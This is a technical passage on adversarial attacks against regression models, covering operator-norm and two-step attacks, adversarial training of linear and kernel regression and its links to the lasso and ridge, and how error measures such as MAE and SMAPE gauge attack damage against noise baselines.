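For large models, J may not fit in memory. An autoencoder, for example, learns to reproduce its own input. If that input is a colour image of 680 by 480 pixels, the network has almost a million inputs and as many outputs, so J has nearly 10¹² entries.

The power method finds the top singular vector without storing J. It multiplies a starting direction by J and then by Jᵀ, rescales the result and repeats. Automatic differentiation can compute both products directly from the network. In the two-input example, starting from (1, 0), the first round gives (25, 20) and the second gives a multiple of (1025, 1000), which is less than one degree from the correct direction.

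*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) uses a version for other norms. With an ℓ∞ budget and ℓ2 outputs, each round keeps only the signs of JᵀJu. This version goes back to a 1974 method by Boyd which, according to *Estimating the matrix p → q norm* (2023), has no rigorous guarantee for arbitrary matrices. In the three-input example, for instance, it never improves on the greedy answer if it starts there, because every round returns the same signs. Starting with the third input alone takes it to the best corner in one round.

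Roth and colleagues prove that PGD becomes the power method if its step size is unlimited, no ReLU unit switches on or off within the perturbation budget, and the loss is the distance between the outputs before and after the attack. They worked with classifier scores, but the mathematics also applies to regression. In their experiments on image classifiers, PGD's perturbations aligned closely with the top singular vectors.

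Repeating the linearisation helps when the model is nonlinear. For Balda and colleagues' colourisation network, the repetition reduced image quality by more than 10 decibels, which is at least a tenfold increase in squared error. For an autoencoder of handwritten digits, however, solving the operator-norm problem once was competitive with the repeated attacks.

### The vanishing gradient

FGSM and PGD, as usually written, can fail completely on this problem. The gradient of the squared change in output, with respect to δ, is

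2J(x + δ)ᵀ(f(x + δ) − f(x))

At δ = 0 the bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero no matter how fragile the model is. FGSM then has no direction to move in, and PGD never leaves its starting point. The unaltered input is a minimum of the loss, so the gradient vanishes there even though the loss rises in every direction. This happens for every input when the reference is the model's own prediction, but only rarely when it is the true value.

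Balda and colleagues had this problem because they did not know the true colours of their images, so they computed the gradient at a random point δ₀ within the budget. To first order, that gradient is 2JᵀJδ₀, so a random start amounts to one round of the power method.

An unlucky starting point can still lead to a weak perturbation. In the two-input example, suppose the attacker picks δ₀ at random from the ℓ∞ box and moves to the corner given by the signs of the gradient. For a tenth of starting points, this is the corner (0.1, −0.1), where the output moves by 0.32 instead of 0.95. More steps do not help, because the gradient has the same signs at that corner and the attack stays there. Three independent starts reduce the chance of missing the better corner to one in a thousand.

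If the model has only one output, the attacker can avoid the problem by raising or lowering f itself instead of a squared difference. Meng and colleagues did something similar with the loss

max{f(x) + t − f(x + δ), 0}

where t is the smallest rise they would accept. Its gradient at the start is −∇f(x), so reducing the loss raises the output straight away. The loss reaches zero once the output has risen by t, so this attack finds a sufficient change, not the largest one.

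Cross-entropy has a nonzero gradient even if the attacker uses the model's predicted class as the label. Its slope with respect to that class's score is −(1 − p), where p is the class's predicted probability, so the slope is −0.1 when p = 0.9. For logistic regression, *Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization* (2018) calls the corresponding factor a residual, the label minus the predicted probability. The label is 0 or 1 and the probability lies strictly between them, so the residual is never zero. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so even a tiny residual produces a full-sized step.

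This advantage depends on having a definite class as the reference, and it disappears if the reference is the model's full list of probabilities. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), which presents a training method for classifiers, uses the full list and so also starts from a zero gradient. The method starts with a random direction and applies the power method to the matrix of second derivatives. One iteration was enough for good results on the paper's benchmarks.

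### When the residual matters

Nguyen and Raff and the researchers behind *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* measured error from the true value, so they could start from the unaltered input. The residual then affects which perturbation is worst. If e = f(x) − y is the model's error before the attack, the squared error afterwards is approximately

‖e‖² + 2eᵀJδ + ‖Jδ‖²

When the budget is very small, the middle term dominates. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2025) shows that squared error grows fastest in the direction Jᵀe, which is generally not the top singular vector. As the budget grows, the last term matters more and shifts the worst perturbation towards the top singular vector.

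Both cases occur in the two-input example at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. Suppose the first prediction is 0.5 too high and the second is correct. Following Jᵀe changes only the first input and raises the squared error from 0.25 to 0.80, while following the singular vector raises it to 0.91. If the first prediction is instead 2 too high, following Jᵀe raises the squared error from 4 to 5.45, while following the singular vector raises it to 5.30. The operator norm is therefore a good guide when the model's error is small compared with the change an attack can cause, and a poorer one otherwise.

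Sun studies networks that imitate physics simulators. The simulator can recompute the correct answer for the altered input, so J is the network's Jacobian minus the simulator's. This difference corresponds to w − w* in the linear model.

### The two-step attack of Gupta and colleagues

In *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021) turned the operator-norm solution into a practical two-step attack on tabular data. They measure damage as the output's distance from the true value, where it is available, so that the attack still works on inaccurate models.

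1. Linearise the model, assume for the moment that y ≈ f(x), and find the perturbation that maximises ‖Jδ‖.
2. Run the actual model on this perturbation and on its opposite, and keep whichever puts the prediction further from y.

The second step is necessary because δ and −δ change a linear function's output by the same amount in opposite directions. Suppose a house is worth £500,000, the model predicts £480,000, and the attack can move the prediction by £15,000 either way. Moving it down gives £465,000, an error of £35,000. Moving it up gives £495,000, an error of £5,000, so an attack with the wrong sign would make the model more accurate. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) identifies the same ambiguity in classifiers and also resolves it by testing both signs.

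The test can settle other ties too. In the two-input example, an ℓ1 attacker can change either input in either direction, which gives four candidates that are equally good to first order. If the first prediction is 0.5 too high, raising the first input gives an error of 0.89, while the other three candidates give at most 0.71.

With one output, ignoring the residual in the first step does not weaken the attack, because the linear problem has only two directions, up and down, and the second step tries both. For a linear model, the result is exactly the worst case. With several outputs, trying both signs cannot recover a direction that the first step did not consider. For example, when the first prediction was 2 too high, following Jᵀe increased the error more than following the singular vector, but Jᵀe is not among the candidates under an ℓ2 budget.

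Gupta and colleagues give explicit solutions for six pairs of norms, the same six that are not NP-hard in the table above. Their three public datasets each have a single output, so J has only one row and the choice of output norm makes no difference. The experiments support the sign test more than the operator-norm calculation. Refining the ℓ2 solution with a projected gradient method brought only a marginal improvement.

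### Scaling by the input covariance

To put tabular inputs on a common scale, Gupta and colleagues replace the plain budget with

‖Σ^(−1/2) δ‖ ≤ ε

where Σ is usually the covariance matrix of the inputs. It contains the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair. Substituting δ = εΣ^(1/2)u turns the first step into finding the operator norm of JΣ^(1/2), so the same solutions apply.

If Σ contains only variances, the budget measures each change in standard deviations. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 km for a house's distance from the station and 30 m² for its floor area. A budget of 0.1 then allows a change of 0.2 km or 3 m². Gupta and colleagues had already rescaled their inputs to unit variance, which has the same effect, so only the correlations in Σ could make a difference.

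Correlations can change which attack is worst. Suppose both inputs in the example have unit variance and a correlation of −0.9, so that one is usually high when the other is low. Raising both together uses up the scaled budget quickly because it breaks this pattern. Under the ℓ2 version of that budget, the worst perturbation raises one input and lowers the other by about 0.097. It moves the output by 0.31, compared with 0.67 under the plain budget. The scaled budget is a better model of an attacker who has to get past a check for odd combinations of values, but an attacker who faces no such check has no reason to keep to the usual pattern.

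### Attacks on some of the inputs

An attacker may control only some of the inputs. Gupta and colleagues handle this with a diagonal matrix D that has a 1 for each input under attack and a 0 for the rest. Replacing Σ^(1/2) with DΣ^(1/2)D restricts the search to the chosen inputs. They warn against solving the full problem and then deleting the changes to inputs the attacker can't control. In the two-input example, the full ℓ2 solution changes each input by 0.071. Deleting the second change leaves an output shift of 0.35, but using the whole budget on the first input gives 0.50.

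Gupta and colleagues use the mask to leave categorical inputs unchanged. Their industrial dataset, for predicting flight arrival times, includes 19 airlines and six categories of aircraft. Models often one-hot encode such inputs, giving each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. A gradient attack might change one airline's column to 0.9 and another's to 0.1, which describes no real flight. An attacker could switch the airline completely, but that is a large change to the record, and the researchers argue that it would be easy to detect. In their tests, attacking only the continuous inputs did about as much damage. An attacker who could falsify the airline would do better to try all 19 values than to follow a gradient.

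In other sparse attacks, the attacker can choose any k inputs to change. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, search for such attacks with differential evolution, which improves a pool of candidate perturbations by trial and error and needs no gradients. If each chosen input can change by up to ε, the triangle inequality shows that, to first order, the output can move by at most ε times the sum of the lengths of the k longest columns of J. In the example, this bound is 0.50 for one input, which an attacker can reach, and 1.00 for two, where the true maximum is 0.95. The bound is loose when the columns point in very different directions.

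Changing one pixel of a colour image means changing three inputs, its red, green and blue values. Balda and colleagues therefore divide the inputs into groups, use their greedy method to choose the signs of the changes within each group, and attack the group with the greatest effect. A group of three has only four sign patterns to compare, counting opposite patterns as one. To change more pixels, they repeat the attack on new groups. An autoencoder for small photographs withstood changes to a single pixel, but an attack on 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image, distorted its output much more than random changes to 100 pixels did.

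## The exact worst case for linear regression

For a linear model, an exact formula gives the worst perturbation's effect on the squared error, so the attacker does not have to search for that perturbation. The same formula explains the effect of training the model to withstand the attack.

Let r = y − w·x be the residual. After the attack, the squared error is (r − w·δ)². By choosing δ, the attacker can give w·δ any value between −ε‖w‖∗ and ε‖w‖∗, where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm. The error is largest when w·δ takes an extreme value with the opposite sign to r, so

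max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (y − w·(x + δ))² = (|r| + ε‖w‖∗)²

Ribeiro and colleagues base their analysis of linear regression on this identity, which also appears in several earlier papers.

Take w = (3, −2, 1) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 again, which let the attack move the prediction by 0.6. If the residual is 0, the squared error rises from 0 to 0.36. If the residual is 2, it rises from 4 to 2.6² = 6.76, an increase of 2.76. Expanding the square shows where the difference comes from:

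(|r| + ε‖w‖∗)² = r² + 2ε‖w‖∗|r| + ε²‖w‖∗²

The cross term accounts for 2.4 of the 2.76. The prediction moves by 0.6 in both cases, but squared error increases more where the model is already wrong. Absolute error would increase by 0.6 in both cases.

The adversarial risk is the expected error when the attacker replaces every input with the worst one within the budget. Here it equals the mean squared error, plus 2ε‖w‖∗ times the mean absolute error, plus ε²‖w‖∗². In *Robust Linear Regression*, Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023) study Gaussian inputs, for which the mean absolute error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the root-mean-square error, so the risk depends only on the root-mean-square error and ‖w‖∗. They show that the simpler expression (root-mean-square error + ε‖w‖∗)² overstates the risk by at most about 11%.

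### The same shift on a linear classifier

If the same function is used as a classifier, the attack can change the class only of inputs that score within 0.6 of zero. Attacking an input that is already misclassified does not add to the error count, whereas in regression the attack adds the most error on inputs the model already predicts badly.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, changes more smoothly. For logistic regression it equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score multiplied by the true label, +1 or −1. The attack lowers m by ε‖w‖∗, which raises the loss by 0.005 when m = 5, by 0.30 when m = 0.3 and by 0.597 when m = −5. The slope of the loss is never steeper than 1, so the increase never exceeds ε‖w‖∗, which is 0.6 here. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the penalty from the attack can disappear as the classifier grows confident in its correct answers.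 In regression, a penalty of ε²‖w‖∗² remains even when every prediction is perfect.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training fits a model to the worst perturbed version of each training example. For a neural network, this usually means running an attack such as PGD inside every training step. For linear regression, the formula replaces the attack, and training minimises

(1/n) Σ (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖∗)²

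over the n training examples. This function is convex, so it has no local minima in which training could get stuck.

The result resembles two standard methods for keeping coefficients small. The lasso adds λ‖w‖₁ to the average squared error, where λ sets the penalty's strength, and tends to make some coefficients exactly zero. Ridge regression adds λ‖w‖₂² instead, which shrinks all the coefficients but usually eliminates none. Training against ℓ∞ attacks penalises ‖w‖₁, as the lasso does, and training against ℓ2 attacks penalises ‖w‖₂, which ridge regression penalises in squared form. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on records of 442 diabetes patients, predicting the progress of the disease from ten measurements. As the attack budget grew, the coefficients under ℓ∞ training changed in almost the same way as the lasso's coefficients did when λ grew.

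The match is exact under three conditions: the true values are not negative, each input averages zero over the training set, and ‖w‖∗ is at most the smallest value of yᵢ/‖xᵢ‖. The third condition ensures that no prediction exceeds its true value, so every residual is positive or zero and the absolute-value signs can go. Because the inputs average zero, so do the predictions, and the average residual equals the average true value, ȳ. The training objective becomes

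mean squared error + 2εȳ‖w‖∗ + ε²‖w‖∗²

The last two terms depend only on ‖w‖∗, so the solution is also a lasso or ridge solution for some λ, although no simple formula gives that λ. These conditions are restrictive because they describe a model with no constant term that never predicts too high. Subtracting the mean from the true values, a common first step, violates the first condition. Ribeiro and colleagues also derive an approximate match for inputs with a symmetric distribution around zero, without the other restrictions.

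The argument is simpler for Gaussian inputs, because the adversarial risk then depends only on the root-mean-square error and ‖w‖∗, and increases with both. The best model must therefore have the lowest squared error possible for its value of ‖w‖∗, as lasso and ridge solutions do. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, reaches a similar result for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the coefficients after each new example. With ℓ2 attacks and Gaussian inputs, if training converges, it converges to a ridge solution.

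The cross term acts like a lasso penalty whose strength is 2ε times the average absolute residual, so the penalty grows when noisier data produce larger residuals. With the lasso itself, the analyst has to raise λ in proportion to the noise to keep the usual guarantee on prediction error. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a comparable guarantee for ℓ∞ training in which ε does not depend on the noise level and only has to shrink roughly as √(log d / n), where d is the number of inputs. But this guarantee concerns accuracy on unaltered data, and someone who expects a real attack of a given size has no reason to shrink ε as data accumulate.

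### Exact fits and zero models

Adversarial training differs most from the lasso and ridge regression at very small and very large budgets. Suppose there are two training examples with three inputs each. The inputs (1, 0, 0) have a true value of 3, and the inputs (0, 1, 0) have a true value of 1. Training against ℓ∞ attacks gives these results:

| Budget ε | Coefficients | Predictions (true values 3 and 1) |
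|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | (3, 1, 0) | 3 and 1 |
| Just above 0.5 | About (2, 0, 0) | About 2 and 0 |
| 0.6 | (1.15, 0, 0) | 1.15 and 0 |
| 0.75 or more | (0, 0, 0) | 0 and 0 |

At small budgets the adversarially trained model fits the data exactly. Lowering the first two coefficients by t each would leave a residual of t on both examples and reduce the shift available to the attacker by 2εt, so it lowers the worst-case error only if ε is above 0.5. The lasso's coefficients here are (3 − λ, 1 − λ, 0) until the second reaches zero at λ = 1. It fits exactly only when λ = 0, because its penalty grows in proportion to the coefficients, while a tiny residual adds almost nothing to the loss once squared. Adversarial training jumps directly from the lasso's solution at λ = 0 to its solution at λ = 1.

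Ribeiro and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the model has more coefficients than training examples and no example's inputs are a weighted sum of the others'. Many sets of coefficients then fit the data exactly, and adversarial training picks the one with the smallest ‖w‖∗ if and only if

0 < ε ≤ 1/(n‖α‖∞)

Here α is the list of n numbers that maximises α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1, where X is the matrix with one training example per row. In the example, α = (1, 1), which gives the threshold of 0.5. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 inputs, the training error dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted budget. An exact fit reproduces any noise in the training values, so a small budget does not guarantee a good model.

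The zero model ignores its inputs, so no attack can move its predictions. It minimises the training objective if and only if

ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁

This result does not depend on how many coefficients the model has. Near w = 0, small coefficients u lower the sum of squared errors by about 2u·Xᵀy, but the attack adds about 2ε‖u‖∗‖y‖₁. Above the threshold, the attack adds more than the coefficients remove for every nonzero u. The threshold explains a difference that Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) had noticed in the diabetes data in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*. Ridge coefficients decayed slowly towards zero, but under ℓ2 adversarial training they all collapsed to zero at a budget of about 0.3.

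### Matching the training norm to the attack

Training against one kind of attack may give little protection from another. For example, suppose two models each have 10,000 inputs. The first has a single coefficient of 1 and the rest are zero, while the second has 10,000 coefficients of 0.01. Both have an ℓ2 norm of 1, so training against ℓ2 attacks penalises them equally. Their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 100, so an ℓ∞ attacker can move the second model's prediction 100 times as far.

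‖w‖₁ can be up to √d times ‖w‖₂. The same factor appears in Ribeiro and colleagues' bound on the damage from ℓ∞ attacks when a model has the smallest ℓ2 norm among models that fit the training data exactly. However, ‖w‖₂ never exceeds ‖w‖₁, so a model trained to have a small ‖w‖₁ also resists ℓ2 attacks with the same ε, although it may give up more accuracy than it needs to.

Good accuracy on ordinary data does not rule out a mismatch. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) derives conditions under which adding inputs drives the ordinary test error to zero while the error under attack grows without limit. For binary classifiers, *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) finds that when data are scarce, the choice of norm in the penalty matters more as perturbations grow.

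Ordinary training can also favour one norm unintentionally. Gradient descent that starts from zero and stops early behaves much like ridge regression. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that, with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, stopping at the right moment keeps the adversarial risk under ℓ2 attacks to at most 1.69 times the best possible. For attacks that can move some inputs much further than others, they show that every stopping point can be arbitrarily bad.

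One version of the example has two independent inputs with unit variance and true coefficients of 0.1 and 1. The attacker can move the first input by up to 10, the second by up to 0.1, or both by smaller amounts. It makes sense to drop the first coefficient, because it adds little accuracy and gives the attacker most of their power to cause errors. Dropping it lowers the adversarial risk to about 0.04. Gradient descent instead raises both coefficients in proportion, and the best model it passes through has a risk of about 0.91. Rescaling the inputs to match the attack before training largely fixes the problem, but it requires knowing what the attacker can do.

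### Shared budgets, faster solvers and kernels

So far, each example has had its own budget. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, let the attacker take budget from one example and spend it on another. At one end of their family of methods, every example keeps a fixed budget, which is ordinary adversarial training. At the other end, only the average squared budget is fixed, and the worst-case error becomes

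(root-mean-square error + ε‖w‖∗)²

For ℓ∞ attacks, minimising this is equivalent to a known method called the square-root lasso.

With two examples whose residuals are 0 and 2, and a shift of 0.6 for each, the average squared error under attack is 3.56. If the attacker can pool the budget, they put all of it on the second example because of the cross term, and the average rises to 4.06. Stefansson and colleagues extend the thresholds for exact fits and zero models to the whole family, and show that for every member of it the budget can be set without knowing the noise level.

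The original training problem is convex, but general-purpose solvers are slow when there are many inputs. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, speed it up with the identity

(a + b)² = min over 0 < η < 1 of a²/η + b²/(1 − η)

With a residual of 2 and a shift of 0.6, the best η is 2/2.6, and the two terms are 5.2 and 1.56, which add up to 6.76. Fixing the values of η removes the cross terms and turns the problem into a weighted ridge regression, which standard linear algebra can solve. The algorithm alternates between solving this regression and updating the weights. On genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, the algorithm finished in under five minutes, while a general-purpose solver had not converged after a day.

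The same paper compares ℓ∞ training with the lasso on seven datasets under an attack with a budget of 0.2. It reports R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. ℓ∞ training had the higher R² on all seven datasets, with 0.18 against the lasso's −0.37 on one about abalone, but only 0.64 against 0.61 on one about diamonds. However, the researchers had chosen the lasso's λ to suit unaltered data. Since the two methods have such similar solutions, a larger λ would probably have closed much of the gap.

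Kernel models extend the formula to curved functions. They predict from a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples, which is equivalent to a linear model on a transformed, possibly infinite list of features. Finding the worst change to the original input is generally intractable for such a model. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) perturb the features instead, which brings back the closed form

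(|r| + ε‖f‖)²

where ‖f‖ is the norm of the model in the feature space. This is an upper bound on the damage from any input change that moves the features by at most ε. It can be pessimistic, because some feature perturbations do not correspond to any real input.

On the abalone data, the R² scores were as follows:

| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack of 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
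| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature perturbations, ε = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature perturbations, ε = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input perturbations, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The smaller feature budget made the model considerably more robust with almost no loss of accuracy, while the larger one reduced the original score by a third. Training on perturbed inputs barely improved on kernel ridge regression, even against the kind of attack it was meant to resist. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature version is easier to optimise, so the poor result with perturbed inputs may be due more to poor optimisation than to a weakness of the method.

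Training kernel models directly against input attacks remains difficult. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, offer an approximate method for classifiers, which is convex when there are two classes. It requires a loss whose slope is bounded, such as the logistic loss. The slope of squared error is unbounded, so the method does not carry over directly to ordinary regression.

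## Error measures and what each reveals about an attack

Squared error is mathematically convenient for linear regression, but other measures of the same predictions can give a very different impression of the damage from an attack. Some have nearly the same value for an attack as for random noise.

### Errors against the true values

The mean squared error (MSE) is in squared units, so researchers often report its square root, the RMSE. The mean absolute error (MAE) averages the absolute differences between predictions and true values. R² compares the MSE with the variance of the true values:

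R² = 1 − MSE / variance of y

Suppose a model's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5, and the true values have a variance of 125. An attack pushes every prediction 3 units further from its true value.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 25 | 57.9 | +132% |
| RMSE | 5.0 | 7.6 | +52% |
| MAE | 4.0 | 7.0 | +75% |
| R² | 0.80 | 0.54 | −33% |

The same attack produces different percentage changes in different error measures, so a percentage means little unless the measure is named. In *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*, Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025) attacked a linear model that predicts how much a 5G signal weakens on its way to a user in a simulated part of Boston. They report that the MSE rose by 33%, from 38.51 to 51.40, and that R² fell by 10%, from 0.80 to 0.72. The RMSE, which they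 don't report, rose by about 16%, from 6.2 to 7.2 decibels.

Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, recommend R² as the standard measure for regression. An MSE of 0.7 could indicate an excellent model or a useless one, depending on the scale of the true values, whereas an R² of 0.8 is good on any scale. They also point out that R² and MSE always rank models in the same order on the same data. R² therefore adds nothing to MSE for comparing attacks on one test set. It can mislead in comparisons between test sets, because it depends on the variance of the true values. If the variance in the example were 50 instead of 125, the same attack would lower R² from 0.50 to −0.16.

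The choice between MAE and RMSE depends on how much large errors matter. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) found an MAE of 0.33 and an RMSE of 0.51 for a model of Californian house prices that had not been attacked, and attributed the gap to a few luxury homes. A high RMSE under attack is therefore evidence of damage only if it is higher than the RMSE on the same records before the attack.

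### Fooling error

The fooling error is the average distance between the predictions before and after the attack:

fooling error = average of |f(x + δ) − f(x)|

Measuring how far an attack shifts a regression model's predictions requires no true values. The equivalent for classifiers is the share of predictions that change class. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) calls this share the misclassification rate, although an attack may change a wrong prediction to the correct one.

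The fooling error has the same weakness, since it counts movement towards the truth as well as away from it. But it is more useful alongside the MAE. By the triangle inequality, an attack cannot raise the MAE by more than the fooling error. The increase equals the fooling error when every prediction moves directly away from its true value, as in the example above, where both are 3. If half the predictions had moved 3 units closer to the truth instead, without overshooting it, the fooling error would still be 3 but the MAE would not have changed.

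### Percentage errors

Two common measures express errors relative to the size of the quantity predicted. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the true value, and the usual symmetric version (SMAPE) divides it by the average size of the true value and the prediction:

MAPE = average of |f(x) − y| / |y|

SMAPE = average of 2|f(x) − y| / (|f(x)| + |y|)

MAPE grows very large when true values are close to zero. Moving an initially perfect prediction by 0.6 produces an error of 0.6% if the true value is 100, and 600% if it is 0.1. A high MAPE after an attack may therefore come from a few records with tiny true values. Ordinary errors inflate MAPE in the same way. Liu and colleagues tested a model of bicycle hire in Seoul that was wrong by fewer than 15 bicycles on average, but its MAPE was 16.6% because small misses in quiet hours counted as large percentages. MAPE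 is undefined if a true value is exactly zero, and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) notes that some software leaves such records out.

MAPE also treats predictions that are too high differently from those that are too low. In an example from Hyndsight's *Errors on percentage errors*, predicting 100 when the truth is 150 is an error of 33%, while predicting 150 when the truth is 100 is an error of 50%. For a quantity that can't be negative, such as a price, an attack that lowers predictions can't push the MAPE above 100%, but one that raises them has no such limit.

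The usual SMAPE has a maximum of 2, but it can't measure an attack's effect where the true value is zero. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, points out that it equals 2 there regardless of the forecast. If an attack changes a prediction from 0.01 to 50, the score is 2 both before and after. Kolassa concludes that nobody should use the measure. Hyndsight also lists several published definitions, some of which can give negative values.

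There are safer ways to make errors comparable across datasets. One is to divide the total error by the total of the true values, which works unless that total is close to zero. For forecasting, *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposes dividing the MAE by that of a very simple forecast, such as repeating the last observation. For data with no time order, the simple forecast can be the average of the true values. A score above 1 after an attack then means the model has become less accurate than a guess that ignores the inputs.

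### The SMAPE of Gupta and colleagues

Gupta and colleagues, whose two-step attack uses the Jacobian, measured damage with a different formula under the same name. It does not compare a prediction with the truth. It compares the error after the attack with the error before it. Let b be the absolute error on a record before the attack and a the absolute error afterwards. Their measure, which can be called growth SMAPE to keep the two apart, is

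growth SMAPE = average of 2(a − b) / (a + b), over the records where a > b

Suppose the true value is 100 and an attack changes the prediction from 99 to 97. The usual SMAPE after the attack is about 0.03, because 97 is close to 100. The growth SMAPE is 1.0, because the error has tripled. Both measures have a ceiling of 2, so they are easy to confuse.

Growth SMAPE depends only on the ratio of the two errors, so it is independent of units. An error that grows from 0.01 to 0.03 scores 2 × 0.02 / 0.04 = 1.0. An error that grows from 1.00 to 1.02 has increased by the same amount but scores 2 × 0.02 / 2.02, or about 0.02. This difference in scores is meaningful, since tripling the error of a precise instrument may matter more than adding 2% to the error of a crude one.

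The score also penalises models that are more accurate before the attack. A model whose error rises from 0.01 to 0.03 scores 1.0, while one whose error rises from 0.10 to 0.15 scores 0.4, even though the second model's error grew by more and ended up five times as large as the first's. When the clean error is tiny, the score is close to its ceiling almost regardless of the attack. Starting from 0.0001, an increase of 0.02 scores 1.98, and an increase of 2 scores 1.9998.

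Counting only the records where the error rose causes a bigger problem when an attack is compared with random noise. Suppose two records each have an error of 0.10. Noise raises one to 0.15 and lowers the other to 0.05, so the MAE stays at 0.10. Growth SMAPE excludes the second record and gives the noise a score of 0.4. An attack that raised both errors to 0.15 would also score 0.4.

Restoring the dropped records does not fully solve this. The fall from 0.10 to 0.05 scores −0.67, so the noise would average −0.13, as though it had improved the model. A simpler fix is to apply the formula once, to the MAE before and after, which gives 0 for the noise and 0.4 for the attack.

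### The attack compared with noise on four datasets

Gupta and colleagues tested their attack on three public datasets and one industrial one, using fully connected ReLU networks. The public datasets cover the hourly output of a power plant (9,568 records with four inputs), quality ratings of red wine (1,599 records with eleven inputs) and the age of abalone, a shellfish (4,177 records with eight inputs). The industrial data cover flight arrival times, with 739,891 records in the test set alone. For comparison, they also added random Gaussian, uniform or binary noise, rescaled to the same budget as the attack.

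The table gives the results for the larger of the two ℓ2 budgets on each dataset. A range covers the three kinds of noise.

| | Power plant | Wine | Abalone | Flight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| MAE, no attack | 0.0064 | 0.47 | 1.68 | 0.0092 |
| MAE, noise | 0.0068–0.0069 | 0.47–0.48 | 1.68 | 0.0107 |
| MAE, attack | 0.0142 | 0.66 | 2.40 | 0.0325 |
| Fooling error, noise | 0.0025–0.0027 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0051–0.0054 |
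| Fooling error, attack | 0.0080 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.0240 |
| Growth SMAPE, noise | 0.50–0.56 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.08–0.09 | 0.65–0.67 |
| Growth SMAPE, attack | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.24 |

The attack did more damage than noise on every dataset and by every measure, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. On flight times, the attack multiplied the MAE by 3.5, while noise raised it by 16%. Yet the growth SMAPE for noise was 0.65, which would normally correspond to an error that had nearly doubled. Applying the same formula to the MAEs gives 1.12 for the attack and 0.15 for noise, which is a fairer comparison.

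On the wine data, growth SMAPE is only slightly higher for the attack (0.56) than for noise (0.48–0.51). The fooling error separates the two clearly, at 0.21 for the attack and 0.09 for noise, and the MAE separates them even better because noise hardly changed it. At the smaller budget of 0.1, Gaussian noise slightly lowered the MAE, from 0.47 to 0.46, yet its growth SMAPE was 0.34, not far below the attack's 0.41.

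Comparing the MAE with the fooling error shows why the attack is so much more harmful than noise. On flight times, the attack moved predictions by 0.0240 on average and raised the MAE by 0.0233, so nearly all of the movement was away from the truth. The attack's sign test causes this. Noise moved predictions by at least 0.0051 but raised the MAE by only 0.0015, because many of its movements reduced existing errors. The paper's histograms also show noise lowering the error on some records and raising it on others.

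A power plant's output runs to hundreds of megawatts, so the MAE of 0.0064 must have been calculated on rescaled values. The flight-time errors have no stated unit either, so it is hard to say whether they would matter to an air traffic controller. The paper also gives two values, 0.96 and 0.91, for the growth SMAPE of what appears to be the same attack on flight times at a budget of 0.1.

The abalone noise also seems suspiciously weak. The model has about ten inputs once its one categorical input is split into columns. For a roughly linear function of ten inputs, a random ℓ2 perturbation moves the output about a quarter as far, on average, as the worst one of the same length. The attack's fooling error should therefore be about 4 times the noise's, but it is 14 times as large. Curvature probably doesn't explain the gap, because doubling the attack's budget also doubled its effect. The cause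 may be the covariance scaling in the budget, which allows longer perturbations along directions in which the inputs usually vary together, as abalone measurements do because they all grow with the animal. If the researchers rescaled the noise in the plain norm, the noise and the attack were not the same size.

### Choosing a noise baseline

Comparing an attack with noise separates the effect of deliberate manipulation from the model's general sensitivity to input errors. If noise does as much harm as the attack, a faulty sensor is as much of a threat as an adversary. The outcome of the comparison depends on the kind of noise, as the flight-time results at a budget of 0.1 show.

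| Norm of the budget | Fooling error, Gaussian noise | Fooling error, binary noise | Fooling error, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.0008 | 0.0007 | 0.0095 |
| ℓ2 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 | 0.0118 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.0047 | 0.0099 | 0.0220 |

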